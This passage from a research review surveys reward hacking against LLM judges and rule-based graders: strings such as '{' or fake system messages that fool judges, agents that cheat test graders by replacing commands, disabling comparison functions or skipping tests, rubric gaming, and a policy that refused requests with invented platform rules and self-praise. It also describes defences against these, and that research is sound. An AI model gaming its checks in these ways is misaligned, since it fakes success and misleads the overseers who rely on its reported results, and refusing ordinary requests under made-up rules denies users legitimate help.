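Qwen2.5-72B was far easier to fool than the 7-billion-parameter version. The researchers suspect that large models solve the problem themselves and then compare the reference with their own answer instead of the policy's. Removing the question from the prompt makes this harder, and it cut the average rate at which Qwen2.5-72B was fooled on MATH from 78.7% to 2.8%. On open-domain questions, the rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%, and a judge may need to see such questions to grade the answers properly. Letting the judge reason first and taking a majority of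 five verdicts did not reliably help, and it raised Qwen2.5-7B's rate on grade-school maths from 12.8% to 87.6%.

The two Master-RM judges are the researchers' remedy. They started from an existing set of 160,000 graded responses and picked 20,000 of its questions. GPT-4o-mini answered these step by step, and the researchers kept only the first sentence of each answer, which usually restates the task without solving it. They labelled all these fragments as wrong and fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models on the combined data. This needs neither a rule nor a human grader, because a response that stops before giving an answer can't be correct. (A few first sentences may have contained the answer to an easy question, which would make their labels wrong.)

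The training data contained none of the ten test strings, so the judges had learned something more general than a list of banned phrases. But the fragments account for only part of the improvement. Multi-sub RM, the same 7-billion-parameter model trained on only the original 160,000 examples, already averaged 1.1%, down from 12.6% without that training. The fragments helped most on open-domain questions, where they cut the average from 5.2% to 0.7%.

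Master-RM-7B did not become noticeably stricter with good answers. Its chance-corrected agreement with human graders was 0.90, compared with 0.91 for Multi-sub RM. These tests all used fixed responses, so they don't show whether a policy could learn to fool the new judge over thousands of training steps.

### Training a policy against a retrained judge

Li, Wu and Liu (2025), in *AdvJudge-Zero*, did run that kind of test, with a judge of their own. They first used an automated search to find short, natural-looking strings that change a judge's verdict from "no" to "yes". They tried the strings on six general-purpose judges with four sets of questions, and in 22 of the 24 combinations, more than 90% of the questions had at least one string that worked. This is a worst case, because each string replaced the whole response and the search had found hundreds of strings for some judges. When they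 added the strings to the end of ordinary wrong answers, the share was at most 23% for the Qwen and Gemma judges, 27.5% for a small Llama judge and 58.1% for Omni-Judge.

They then retrained Qwen3-30B, one of the six, on 10,000 examples. Half were correct answers in untidy formats, which the judge should accept. The other half were a mix of bare strings, realistic wrong answers and strings embedded in plausible solutions. The correct answers matter because a judge trained only on answers to reject can learn to reject everything.

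Finally, they trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen policy with GRPO, using either the original or the retrained judge as the reward. They ran each condition ten times with different random seeds, and each run produced 8,000 responses. They counted a run as collapsed if the judge wrongly accepted at least 200 responses.

| | MATH, original judge | MATH, retrained judge | GSM8K, original judge | GSM8K, retrained judge |
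|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean false positives per run | 655 | 42 | 665 | 27 |
| Median false positives per run | 168 | 40 | 86 | 17 |
| Collapsed runs | 5 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Share of accepted responses that were correct | 52.5% | 87.9% | 78.6% | 96.7% |
| Share of all responses that were correct | 15.4% | 19.0% | 6.2% | 12.8% |

A single GSM8K run produced 5,629 false positives, so the medians are more representative than the means. The accuracy figures are rough, since a response counted as correct if the reference answer appeared anywhere in it. Even so, collapses fell from eight in 20 runs to none, which is strong evidence that retraining helped in this setting.

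About 88% of the false positives under the original judge were empty responses. Retraining the judge reduced these from 11,594 to 74 across the 20 runs, even though the researchers had searched for strings that fooled it, not for empty responses. A one-line rule that rejects empty responses would have caught all of them with almost no computation. It would have missed the other false positives, including responses that imitated the formatting of a chat transcript, and the policy might have produced more of those once empty responses stopped working.

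The original judge accepted fewer wrong answers from a stronger policy. In three runs on MATH, a 7-billion-parameter policy produced between 96 and 191 false positives. It could solve more of the problems, so fooling the judge could add less to its reward.

Li and colleagues also used General-verifier as the only reward for the small policy, and all five runs collapsed. When a response stopped before giving an answer, the judge often supplied one in its own reasoning and then approved the response. Huang and colleagues had seen no hacking with the same judge, but they used it after a rule-based check and trained a larger policy.

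Retraining did not remove every weakness. The researchers repeated the search with a different random seed and collected 3,954 strings that the first search had missed. At least one of these strings worked on 10.25% of questions with the retrained Qwen3-30B, and on 8.75%, 12.25% and 31% with the other three retrained judges. Qwen3-30B's figure on the earlier test strings had been only 0.42%, but part of the increase may come from the size of the new pool, since a larger pool is more likely to contain a string that works. A search aimed directly at the retrained Qwen3-30B found no working strings in 807 attempts.

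### Choosing which wrong answers to train on

Retraining can also make a judge much worse. The result depends heavily on which examples are selected, as it did for Omni-Judge, a specialised maths grader built on a Llama model. Li and colleagues had 265 strings to train it on and tested it on 572 others found with different model families. Before retraining, at least one test string fooled it on 30.4% of questions.

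| Strings used for retraining | Questions on which a test string worked | Correct answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 5, each of a different type | 1.25% | 83.5% |
| 10, spread over nine types | 3.99% | 100% |
| 20, spread over the types as far as possible | 12.5% | 100% |
| 50, of which 41 added strings came from two types | 99.92% | 100% |
| The 10 that had fooled judges most often | 98.17% | 100% |
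| All 265, with equal weight for each type | 10.0% | 100% |

A developer who collects the answers that fooled the judge most often would likely end up with a set like the one in the fifth row. Those ten strings were so alike that the judge learned to reject them but became far easier to fool with others. The first row shows the opposite failure, a judge that is rarely fooled but rejects one correct answer in six.

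Each row comes from a single training run, so the exact figures could be due to chance. A similar test on a Qwen-based judge gave rates between 0.5% and 1% whether the researchers used 5, 10, 20 or 50 strings. They attribute the difference to Omni-Judge's training pool, in which a few types of string made up most of the examples. Fine-tuning can still make a judge easier to fool, as it also did with the judge in Huang and colleagues' cascade.

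Once a policy in training has collapsed onto one trick, nearly all of its wrongly accepted responses repeat that trick. A developer who adds them all to the judge's training data gets thousands of examples of a single pattern.

### Updating the judge during training

Stopping to retrain the judge gives the policy time to exploit it in between. Co-training avoids this by updating both models at every step. In *Cooper*, each step goes as follows:

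1. The policy writes 16 responses to each problem. The judge compares them with the reference answer and gives each a score between 0 and 1, and GRPO updates the policy.
2. Math-Verify checks the same responses, and the method picks one that it accepts.
3. A language model rewrites that response so that it ends in a wrong answer. Math-Verify checks the rewritten version, and the model tries again if the rule still accepts it.
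4. The judge trains on the pair as a reward model trains on a human preference, which widens the gap between its two scores.

This design relies mainly on the rule's acceptances, and a rejection is more trustworthy than usual when another model has deliberately made the answer wrong. The two responses share most of their wording and layout, so the judge can't tell them apart by style and has to look at the answer. That may be why the method works even though it never trains the judge on the policy's own answers that fooled it.

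Hong and colleagues trained two small models on 10,000 maths problems and averaged their accuracy over five benchmarks.

| Reward | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 54.9% | 38.5% |
| Rule (Math-Verify) | 57.5% | 42.2% |
| Judge, never updated | 38.9% | 24.8% |
| Judge, updated at every step | 58.0% | 42.7% |

With the fixed judge, the Qwen model's training reward jumped to nearly 1 at around step 120, and its accuracy fell. The reward stayed near 0.5 with the updated judge, and accuracy kept rising. Before training, the fixed judge graded 89.4% of the maths responses in a benchmark correctly, compared with 82.2% for xVerify-3B-Ia, the judge that had survived Huang and colleagues' cascade. The updated judge scored about the same, at around 89.7%, so accuracy on a static benchmark again did not predict the hacking.

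Co-training kept the policy from collapsing, but it beat the rule alone by only half a point. Since the method already runs the rule on every problem, a developer with similar problems could use the rule as the reward and skip the judge. Co-training would help more on problems where the rule misses many correct answers, but the judge would also have fewer pairs to train on there. If Math-Verify accepts none of the 16 responses to a problem, the method can't form a pair from them. If the policy already produced only nonsense, there would be no pairs at all, so the judge's updates have to begin before the policy collapses.

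### Training a model to attack the judge

Most tasks have no rule to supply labels. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, use disagreement between two reward models instead. Their method, Adv-RM, trains a separate policy whose only purpose is to find responses that the first reward model likes and the second one doesn't. If the two scores are R₁ and R₂, this attacker earns

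R₁ − λR₂ if R₁ is above a threshold, and R₁ − C otherwise

The threshold is the average score of the starting policy's responses to the same prompt, and C is large enough that the second case is always worse. λ is usually greater than 1. With λ at 10, a response that scores 1 on the first model and −2 on the second gives the attacker 21, while a good response that scores 1.5 on both gives it −13.5.

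The researchers keep the attacks that score above the threshold and on which the two models disagree unusually strongly. They pair each with an ordinary response that scored above average and label the ordinary one as better. They add about 1,000 such pairs to the original human preferences, retrain the reward model from scratch and let the attacker try again. After two rounds, the attacker no longer succeeded.

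The attacks worked on large, highly rated reward models. For a model with 27 billion parameters, human annotators agreed in 100% of cases that the attacker's response was worse than the one it had outscored. They agreed in 83% of cases for a model with 70 billion parameters and 79% for one with 340 billion. The models had different weaknesses. One gave high scores to responses that merely repeated the prompt, another did not penalize gibberish in the middle of a long text, and the third gave higher scores to responses without punctuation.

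Few of these attacks carried over from one model to another, but this is only limited support for scoring responses with several judges, because the attacker was rewarded for finding responses on which two models disagree. Like an uncertainty penalty, the method misses tricks that fool both models.

Disagreement seems more useful for finding training examples than for adjusting rewards. Its correlation with true quality was −0.70 on the attacker's responses but only −0.05 on ordinary ones, so a penalty would mostly add noise to the rewards for ordinary responses.

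In Bukharin and colleagues' experiments with human preference data, policies kept improving on the starting model for two to three times as many steps when the reward model had been retrained. In a version with synthetic preferences, retraining the reward model made the best policy only slightly better, so the main benefit was that training went wrong later. The procedure took 672 GPU-hours instead of 224. Adding many more than 1,000 attacks made the policy worse, possibly because the attacks were too similar.

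### An attacker and a repairer for programs

The same loop can repair rule-based checks. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) applies it to the programs that grade agents on computer tasks, such as installing software or fixing a bug. In an audit of 1,860 tasks, agents told to look for ways to cheat these programs found at least one in 409 of them. One task required a virtual display with three screen resolutions, and an agent passed by replacing the command that reports the resolutions with a script that printed them.

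The method first moves grading to a separate computer environment and copies over only the files the task is supposed to produce. An attacking model then reads the grading code and tries to earn full marks without doing the task. If it succeeds, and another model confirms that it cheated, a repairing model changes the grading code or the list of files to copy. The attacker then starts again on the repaired version. Here learned models find and label a program's mistakes, the reverse of the arrangement in *Cooper*.

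Each repair must pass three checks before it counts. A reviewer must confirm that the repair hasn't weakened the tests or changed the task. The new grader must still accept every legitimate solution in a stored collection. And a model that has seen neither the grading code nor a solution must be able to solve the task from the original instructions.

The researchers used GPT-5.6-Luna, a relatively weak model, for the repairs on 102 Terminal Bench tasks, then tested the results with stronger agents. The table shows success rates per attempt for Claude Opus 5.

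| State of the grader | Honest attempts | Attacks without hints | Attacks with published tricks | Attacks with the grading code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.1% | 69.9% | 95.4% | 99.3% |
| Moved to a separate environment | 94.4% | 30.1% | 18.3% | 96.1% |
| One repair based on up to 15 attacks | 93.8% | 24.5% | 15.4% | 83.3% |
| Up to 15 rounds of attack and repair | 91.2% | 12.1% | 5.2% | 63.1% |
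| The same, without the three checks | 71.2% | 7.5% | 4.9% | 57.5% |

Moving the grader out of the agent's reach, before any repairs, provided most of the protection against published tricks. Repeated rounds then did better than a single repair because each repair exposed new weaknesses. In one bug-fixing task, the attacker disabled a library function that the tests used to compare numbers. The repairer wrote a replacement, and the attacker found a way to overwrite that too. The repairer then put the comparison directly into the test code, and the attacker tried making up answers for the known test cases, skipping tests and ending the program early.

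An agent that could read the final grading code still cheated successfully in 63% of attempts. This is a demanding test because a policy in training doesn't normally see the code, though it can learn a lot about a grader from millions of rewards. Zeng and colleagues leave reinforcement learning with the repaired graders to future work, so it's not yet known how long the graders would resist cheating during training.

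The last row of the table shows that without the three checks that protect good answers, the repairs stopped slightly more attacks, but the success rate of honest attempts fell by 20 percentage points. The stored solutions prevent some of this damage, but they can't cover every valid approach. In one task, a proposed repair accepted all 11 stored solutions but would have failed a new one, because the new solution needed a file that the repaired grader no longer copied. The fresh attempt to solve the task revealed the problem, and the repairer restored the file while keeping the new defences.

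## Whether gaming stops or moves to the weakest part

The attacker in the bug-fixing task was told to cheat, so after each repair it looked for another trick. A policy in training has no such instructions and can only learn a trick that it happens to write and that then earns a reward, so a loophole can stay open for an entire run without doing any harm. Whether gaming stops or moves after a developer closes one loophole depends on which others the policy already finds by chance.

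### Which loophole a policy finds first

Lyu and colleagues predict this from a pattern's exposure, which is the share of the policy's responses that show the pattern multiplied by the share of problems on which the judge wrongly accepts it. Multiplying by the number of responses per training step gives the number of rewards that the pattern should earn in each step. Their runs had 256 responses per step. If the policy writes a lone "{" in 4% of them and the judge accepts "{" on 63% of problems, the pattern earns

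256 × 0.04 × 0.63 ≈ 6.5 rewards per step

If the policy writes "{" in only 0.3% of its responses, the figure is about 0.5. (All the exposures below are in rewards per step.)

To test the idea, the researchers had to control how often the policy wrote each pattern. Only 19 of 174,760 responses from their original policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, matched any of the 14 nonsense patterns they tracked, so they planted the patterns in a short round of fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. They took 2,000 of the policy's own correct answers and replaced some with strings such as "{", "Thought process:" or a fake system message. Each pattern replaced 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the answers, and the rates rotated across three starting policies so that every pattern was rare in one policy and common in another.

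The 36 main runs used seven judges and included three control runs without planted patterns. Each run lasted 300 steps, with the judge as the only source of reward. Policies exploited the judge in 12 runs, and in all 12 the first pattern they exploited was the one with the highest exposure. That pattern had the highest false-positive rate in only 6 of those 12 runs and was the one the policy wrote most often in only 2. No policy in the main runs exploited a pattern with an exposure below 1.92. By that standard, the "{" in the example is dangerous at 4% but not at 0.3%.

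In six more runs, the researchers planted only two patterns at a time. They chose each pair so that the pattern with the higher exposure was either less acceptable to the judge or less common than the other. They recorded their predictions before training, and the pattern with the higher exposure came first every time. The table shows three of these runs.

| Run | Judge | Pattern | Share of responses | Judge accepts | Exposure | Exploited from |
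|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Claim of authority | 2.1% | 61% | 3.33 | Step 60 |
| 1 | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Empty explanation | 0.6% | 90% | 1.35 | Never |
| 2 | Qwen2.5-7B | "{" | 2.5% | 69% | 4.33 | Step 40 |
| 2 | Qwen2.5-7B | "Thought process:" | 0.7% | 86% | 1.46 | Step 50 |
| 3 | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Empty explanation | 1.4% | 90% | 3.23 | Step 60 |
| 3 | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Fake system message | 1.9% | 30% | 1.43 | Never |

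### Why only hard problems led to exploitation

Lyu and colleagues trained policies on either hard problems, which the original policy had solved in one or two of eight attempts, or easy ones, which it had solved in five to seven. Exploitation occurred only on the hard problems. On the easy ones, even patterns with exposures as high as 9.4 never spread.

The GRPO formula suggests why. If the judge accepts a share q of the responses in a group, the mean reward is q and the standard deviation is √(q(1 − q)). An accepted response therefore has an advantage of

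(1 − q) / √(q(1 − q)) = √((1 − q) / q)

Early in training, the judges that policies could exploit accepted about a fifth of responses to hard problems and nearly two thirds of responses to easy ones. With a small correction for group size, an accepted "{" had an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0 on hard problems and 0.7 to 0.8 on easy ones. Without the division by the standard deviation, as in Dr. GRPO, its advantage would still have been more than twice as large on hard problems as on easy ones.

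The judge also sometimes rejects "{", and each rejection makes the policy less likely to produce it. As in the earlier break-even calculation, a pattern gains on average only if the judge accepts it more often than it accepts the policy's other responses. A score that accounts for this predicted the exploited patterns slightly better than exposure did. The hard and easy problems also came from different sources, so difficulty may not be the whole explanation.

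### Blocking one pattern with a rule

The experiment closest to a hybrid verifier repeated four of the hard-problem runs, adding only a gate of the kind described earlier. A program rejected every response that matched a pattern chosen to catch one trick, and the judge graded the rest.

The policy ended up gaming the judge in all four runs. In two of them, the program blocked the pattern that the judge accepted most often. This didn't change which pattern the policy exploited first, because it had been exploiting a different one. In the other two, the program blocked the pattern that the policy had exploited, and the policy exploited another one instead, starting only 10 and 20 steps later than before.

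Exposure correctly predicted which pattern would take over in three of the four cases. In the fourth, the pattern with the next-highest exposure was a fake system message. The judge accepted it 30% of the time, barely more than its 26% acceptance rate for the policy's responses overall, so the pattern did not spread. A claim of authority with slightly lower exposure took over instead.

These results show that a policy at first learns the mistake it already makes often enough to be rewarded for, even if the verifier accepts other mistakes more readily. The weakest part of a verifier therefore depends partly on the policy, and a judge's worst flaw may do no harm while a milder one ruins the run.

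The policy can still switch later to the pattern the judge accepts most often. In the second run in the table, it exploited "{" from step 40. Once "{" filled most of each group, the average reward approached 0.69, the rate at which the judge accepts it, so only a pattern with a higher acceptance rate could score above average. "Thought process:", at 86%, began to spread at step 50 and had replaced "{" by the end. The same thing happened in two more of the six runs. But in the first run in the table, the policy had stopped writing empty explanations by the time they would have earned more reward, so it kept claiming authority.

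How far gaming can move also depends on how many other loopholes the judge has. The two newest judges that Lyu and colleagues tested have very few. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B accepts "{" on 84.7% of problems, but the only other patterns it accepts are "Thought process:", on 3.2%, and a fake system message, on 0.6%. If a rule rejected "{" and the policy wrote "Thought process:" in 4.4% of its responses, about as often as any starting policy did, the exposure would be 0.36, far too low for exploitation in these runs. With this judge, a one-line rule might end the gaming instead of moving it, though nobody has tried it. Qwen3.8-27B accepts "Thought process:" on 1.5% of problems, "True" on 0.4% and nothing else on the list. The researchers didn't train a policy against it because no pattern could have reached the necessary exposure.

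All of this evidence comes from one small policy trained on maths problems with whole-number answers. In the main runs, planted strings made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples, far more than a normal policy would see. Only four runs blocked a pattern, and none of those also used an answer-matching rule. A larger policy might also invent tricks not on the list of 14.

The threshold of 1.92 is unlikely to hold elsewhere either. In Egashira and colleagues' experiments, which also used 256 responses per step, "Let me verify" initially earned about 15 rewards per step, yet training eliminated it. Exposure measures how often a trick earns a reward, but not how quickly correct answers are spreading at the same time.

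### Which loophole to close

Counting a verifier's errors is a poor way to decide which ones to fix. In experiments on single-digit multiplication, Li and colleagues compared two repairs to a verifier that accepted two wrong answers to each of 64 problems. One wrong answer was the same for every problem, and the other was different each time. Each repair removed 64 errors, so a static test would give them the same score.

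After training, accuracy was 98.7% when the researchers had removed the shared answer and 90.9% when they had removed the scattered ones. With triple the learning rate, the gap grew from 8 points to 38. The average training reward was at least 0.973 in every case, so a developer watching it would not have noticed a problem.

A repair can also describe a trick too narrowly. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) simulates a society that keeps patching loopholes in its rules during training. Over 100 iterations, the policies kept accumulating loopholes. In simulations of drug patents and credit cards, their proposals followed the wording of the patches more closely but kept the same underlying exploit. Many of the patches restricted how the exploit looked instead of what made it work. Lyu and colleagues' detectors covered whole families of strings, so a policy couldn't escape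 them by swapping one bracket for another. A rule written after a single failed run might cover fewer variants.

### When the evaluator is fooled too

A lone "{" is easy to recognise as gaming, but on open-ended tasks a policy can learn tricks that stronger judges also accept, and there is no answer key to expose them.

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used gpt-oss-120b as the trusted evaluator and fine-tuned smaller Qwen3 models to imitate its scores. Some of these judges gave a score directly, while others learned from the evaluator's reasoning and reasoned before scoring. The researchers then trained three policies with GRPO for up to 1,200 steps.

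Every policy trained with a non-reasoning judge eventually showed ordinary reward hacking, with the judge's scores rising towards the maximum of 9 while the evaluator's fell. Larger judges only delayed this. Giving the largest judge a rubric written by the evaluator didn't prevent it either, even though the rubric brought the judge's scores on fixed responses closer to the evaluator's.

With the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges, both scores rose together, which would normally indicate success, but a Llama-3.1-8B policy was refusing users' requests. When asked for at least 350 words on habits that lead to success, it wrote that the platform's rules didn't allow it to write text. It then added a marker to suggest that the response was over, followed by a note praising the refusal and an invented rule forbidding this exact request. The researchers inspected more than 100 responses,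 and all of them used the same strategy.

The evaluator gave the refusal a 9. The researchers had already written rules against such tricks into its prompt, and more specific rules didn't help. The policy also fooled GPT-4.1, a judge from a different developer's benchmark setup. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, GPT-4.1 preferred the policy to Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time.

Requiring approval from both the training judge and the much larger evaluator would not have stopped this policy, just as averaging four evaluators didn't stop the one that Rentschler and Roberts trained. The two judges probably had more in common than usual, because one was trained on the other's reasoning. When Liu and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge without the evaluator's reasoning, its agreement with the evaluator was almost the same (85.1 against 85.9, where 100 is perfect).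 But policies then fooled only the training judge, and the evaluator's scores revealed the hacking. Liu and colleagues conclude that the evaluator's reasoning is essential for training an effective judge. That reasoning may also have passed on the evaluator's blind spots, so that a trick that worked on one judge worked on both, though this can't be the full explanation because GPT-4.1 had no part in the training.

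### When the rubric becomes the weak point

With a better judge, gaming can also move to the instructions the judge follows. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* compares policies trained on medical and scientific questions under a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and under a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. Each judge checked responses against a list of criteria. Every 25 steps, the researchers measured how often a panel of three leading models unanimously rejected the credit a response had newly earned on a criterion.

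| Training judge | Medical: wrongly credited | Science: wrongly credited |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The strong judge made about a seventh as many mistakes as the weaker one, but of the same kinds and in nearly the same proportions. For example, both judges gave credit when a response met only half of a two-part criterion. Combining them would therefore help less than their different error rates suggest.

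The researchers then asked the panel to compare the medical policy trained with the strong judge to its starting model. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the starting model on 78.4% when it did not. On a seven-point scale, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

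The rubrics explain much of this. Criteria that reward a response for containing something, such as a fact, disclaimer or type of formatting, carried 90.2% of the weight, while criteria for being correct or leaving something out carried 8.6%. During training, the share of "contains" criteria that responses met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of other criteria met fell slightly. Responses also became 2.8 times as long.

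The strong judge still made a difference. Without the rubric, the panel's overall score for the medical policy fell by about one point after training with the strong judge and by 2.3 points with the weak one. For science, it fell by 0.3 and 1.7 points, respectively. The judges in the comparison without a rubric also had instructions to score conciseness and watch closely for false claims, so a different prompt might have produced a smaller gap.

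### Combinations and judges that held up

Several attempts to stop gaming worked for as long as the researchers kept training. No policy exploited the discriminative judge xVerify. The style check that Froger and colleagues added to Gaia2 prevented further hacking in their follow-up runs.

*Maco-RL* (2026), which trains agents on a mixture of tasks, describes a case where stricter rule-based checks helped make up for the weakness of a language-model judge. The judge was too lenient toward invalid tool calls, which contributed to repeated reward collapses. The developers strengthened the checks on whether actions had run, gave agents fewer steps, and ended an attempt with no reward after any malformed call. Training then stayed stable from step 170 to step 270. Because they made all three changes at once, it's unclear which mattered most, but two of them were deterministic checks for problems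 the judge had been missing.

In the rubric experiments, the strong judge's share of wrong credits didn't rise during training. The medical policy trained with that judge also held its gains on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by doctors. The policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450. The HealthBench results don't show whether the responses were better overall, because 76% of the weight in its criteria also rewards responses for including things.

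A rule that covers only some of the problems may protect the others too. In another version of the multiplication experiment, Li and colleagues started with a model that gave one particular wrong answer about equally often on every problem. Training suppressed that answer even when the verifier accepted it on half of the problems, because the rejections on the other half changed the same parameters. Training no longer suppressed it when the verifier accepted it on every problem. This may be why a reward model did little harm in failed groups as long as a rule graded the remaining prompts. But the model in this experiment had only about 100,000 parameters, and at higher learning rates training sometimes amplified the wrong answer instead of suppressing it.

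Information from outside the verifier can also reverse gaming. Moya and colleagues prove that no correction based only on the verifier's verdicts can guarantee fewer accepted errors without also losing correct responses, because wrong and correct responses earn the same reward once accepted. When they added true labels for some of the accepted responses, they reversed the fall in correctness in a language-model run where reward had been rising.

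### Longer runs

A verifier that resists gaming in one run may fail in a longer one. Liu and colleagues' policies improved slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps before the evaluator's scores shot up. If the researchers had stopped at step 600, they might have reported a modest success and never seen the fake refusals. The stable period in *Maco-RL* lasted 100 steps.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much the point when hacking starts can vary. They took an ordinary judge's score and added a bonus of 0.5 whenever a second judge detected a chosen feature, such as certain words, self-praise or a particular format. They tried four features on two datasets, and hacking began in six of the eight runs, between step 68 and step 478. It didn't appear in the other two, possibly because the feature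 was so rare that the policy needed more time to find it.

On the instruction-following dataset, hacking began at step 116 when the bonus rewarded certain words and at step 478 when it rewarded self-praise. Early in training, the words were slightly more common in successful responses than in unsuccessful ones, while self-praise was less common. A feature that accompanies good work spreads along with it, which agrees with what Egashira and colleagues found for phrases with a positive conditional advantage. The forms of surface imitation that look most like good work may therefore appear first, and an early test could miss the others.

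In Lyu and colleagues' main runs, exploitation began at roughly step 280 divided by the exposure, measured in rewards per step. By that estimate, a pattern that earns 6.5 rewards per step would take over at around step 40, while one that earns 0.5 would need nearly 600 steps, twice as long as the runs lasted. The rarer pattern might never take over, because planted strings tended to fade unless the judge rewarded them. Larger batches also give a policy more chances to find rare tricks. In Huang and colleagues' cascade, the policy discovered "{" without any planted strings, and it wrote 8,192 responses per iteration, 32 times as many as Lyu and colleagues' policy wrote per step.

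### Stronger policies

It's less clear whether stronger policies game their verifiers more. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* repeats the medical experiment with the weak judge on policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters, as well as the original 7 billion. The larger policies scored higher with the panel, so they learned more. But for all three sizes, the share of new credits that were wrong started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

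The judge's strength seems to matter more. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) finds that, within one family of models, policies hack weaker judges faster. It also cites a study in which policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters over-optimized a reward model about equally, and another in which reward model size had the greatest effect.

Greater ability can reduce gaming. In *Honesty Is a Race* (2026), models better at producing evidence a verifier could check bluffed less. The paper contrasts this with earlier work in which more capable policies exploited a badly specified reward more, sometimes after a sudden change in behaviour.

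These findings are compatible if gaming depends on how much reward a trick earns compared with an honest attempt. On a maths problem, a stronger policy is right more often, so it has less to gain from answering "{". On an open-ended question with an incomplete rubric, adding more material can raise the score however capable the policy is. Even in maths, the advantage of a stronger policy may not last. GRPO learns nothing from problems that the policy always solves, so developers have good reason to switch to harder ones, where honest attempts often fail and the policy again has more to gain from tricks.

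## Testing a hybrid verifier before and during training

The loophole a policy finds depends on the policy, the problems and the length of training, so a developer has to take measurements to find it. The measurements that require the fewest resources come before training, when the developer can grade responses of known quality with each checker alone and with the combination. To measure exposure, for example, the developer needs only samples from the untrained policy and the judge's verdicts on each pattern.

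### Selection error and the sign of the gap

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) proposes two measures for testing a verifier. Selection error is the probability that the verifier prefers the worse of two responses of unequal quality, with a tie counting as half an error. The signed gap is the verifier's average score minus the average true score. It is positive if the verifier is too generous and negative if it is too strict.

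The table works out both figures for four invented responses to a maths problem.

| Response | True score | Rule | Judge | Either | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, usual notation | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Correct, unusual notation | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Honest wrong answer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "{" | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **Selection error** | | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| **Signed gap** | | −0.25 | +0.25 | +0.25 | −0.25 |

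Two correct and two wrong responses make four pairs of a correct and a wrong response. The rule gives the second correct response the same score as both wrong ones, and each of these two ties counts as half an error. The judge also makes two half-errors, because it scores "{" the same as both correct responses. All four verifiers have the same selection error, and only the sign of the gap shows which ones "{" can fool.

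For yes-or-no verdicts on right-or-wrong answers, selection error is J in another form. With false-positive rate f and recall t, it equals

f(1 − t) + ½[ft + (1 − f)(1 − t)] = (1 − J) / 2

The first term covers pairs that the verifier ranks in the wrong order, and the bracket covers ties. Selection error therefore shares J's weakness of depending on the responses in the test. For example, without "{" in the table, the judge's selection error would be zero. Unlike J, selection error also works for graded scores.

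### Training against a known true reward

To test whether these figures predict what happens in training, Arunkumar and colleagues needed a task where a program could compute the true reward of every response. They used rules that allow or block an AI agent's actions, such as emailing personal data to a public web domain. Each request has ten features, so there are 124,416 possible requests, few enough for a program to list every smallest set of features that settles a decision.

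The policy had to explain a decision in a few sentences. The true reward combined precision (the share of cited features that matter) with recall (how much of a sufficient reason the explanation cites). The researchers then made faulty versions of this verifier and trained Qwen3-4B with each for 150 steps. The policy's true score started at 0.731. Where the last column has two figures, they come from two runs.

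| Verifier used in training | Selection error | Signed gap | Final true score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Rewards citing enough features, ignores irrelevant ones | 0.209 | +0.185 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Measures recall only | 0.193 | +0.052 | 0.692 |
| Checks only the stated decision | 0.453 | +0.163 | 0.714 |
| Misreads 5% of features | 0.080 | −0.027 | 0.821 |
| Misreads 15% of features | 0.192 | −0.060 | 0.678, 0.648 |
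| Misreads 30% of features | 0.351 | −0.117 | 0.641 |
| Works from rules with one missing | 0.066 | −0.083 | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Confuses similar features | 0.036 | +0.020 | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Uses a language model to read the explanation | 0.090 | −0.067 | 0.865 |

The verifiers in the second and third rows led to explanations padded with irrelevant features, because neither deducts anything for them. In the first run with the "enough features" verifier, the verifier's score on new cases ended at 0.940 while the true score fell to 0.667. One late explanation cited eight features when only three mattered. The explanations had become slightly shorter in word count, so a monitor that tracked length would have missed the padding.

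Checking only the decision stalled learning. Nearly every response stated the right decision, so the whole group received the same reward, and 137 of the 150 steps gave the policy no training signal. Misreading features at random weakened the signal, more so at higher rates. The last three verifiers did little or no harm because GRPO relies on comparisons within a group, and they mostly ranked responses correctly even though their scores were often wrong.

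The language model judge only identified which features an explanation cited, and a program compared them with the exact list. This design is promising for a hybrid, but the evidence comes from a single run, and a judge of overall quality has far more room for error. The language model judge was slightly too strict on the prepared texts but too generous on the policy's own explanations at the start of training, scoring them at 0.884 when the true figure was 0.731.

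Arunkumar and colleagues repeated the experiment with different software, a second model and several other changed settings, and found the same four outcomes. The "enough features" verifier lowered the true score in all ten replication runs, and in seven of them the loss was more than twice its standard error. The losses were smaller than in the original experiment, between 0.017 and 0.096 compared with an average of 0.218, and none of the explanations they tested accounts for the difference. A developer therefore can't predict the size of the loss from the selection error.

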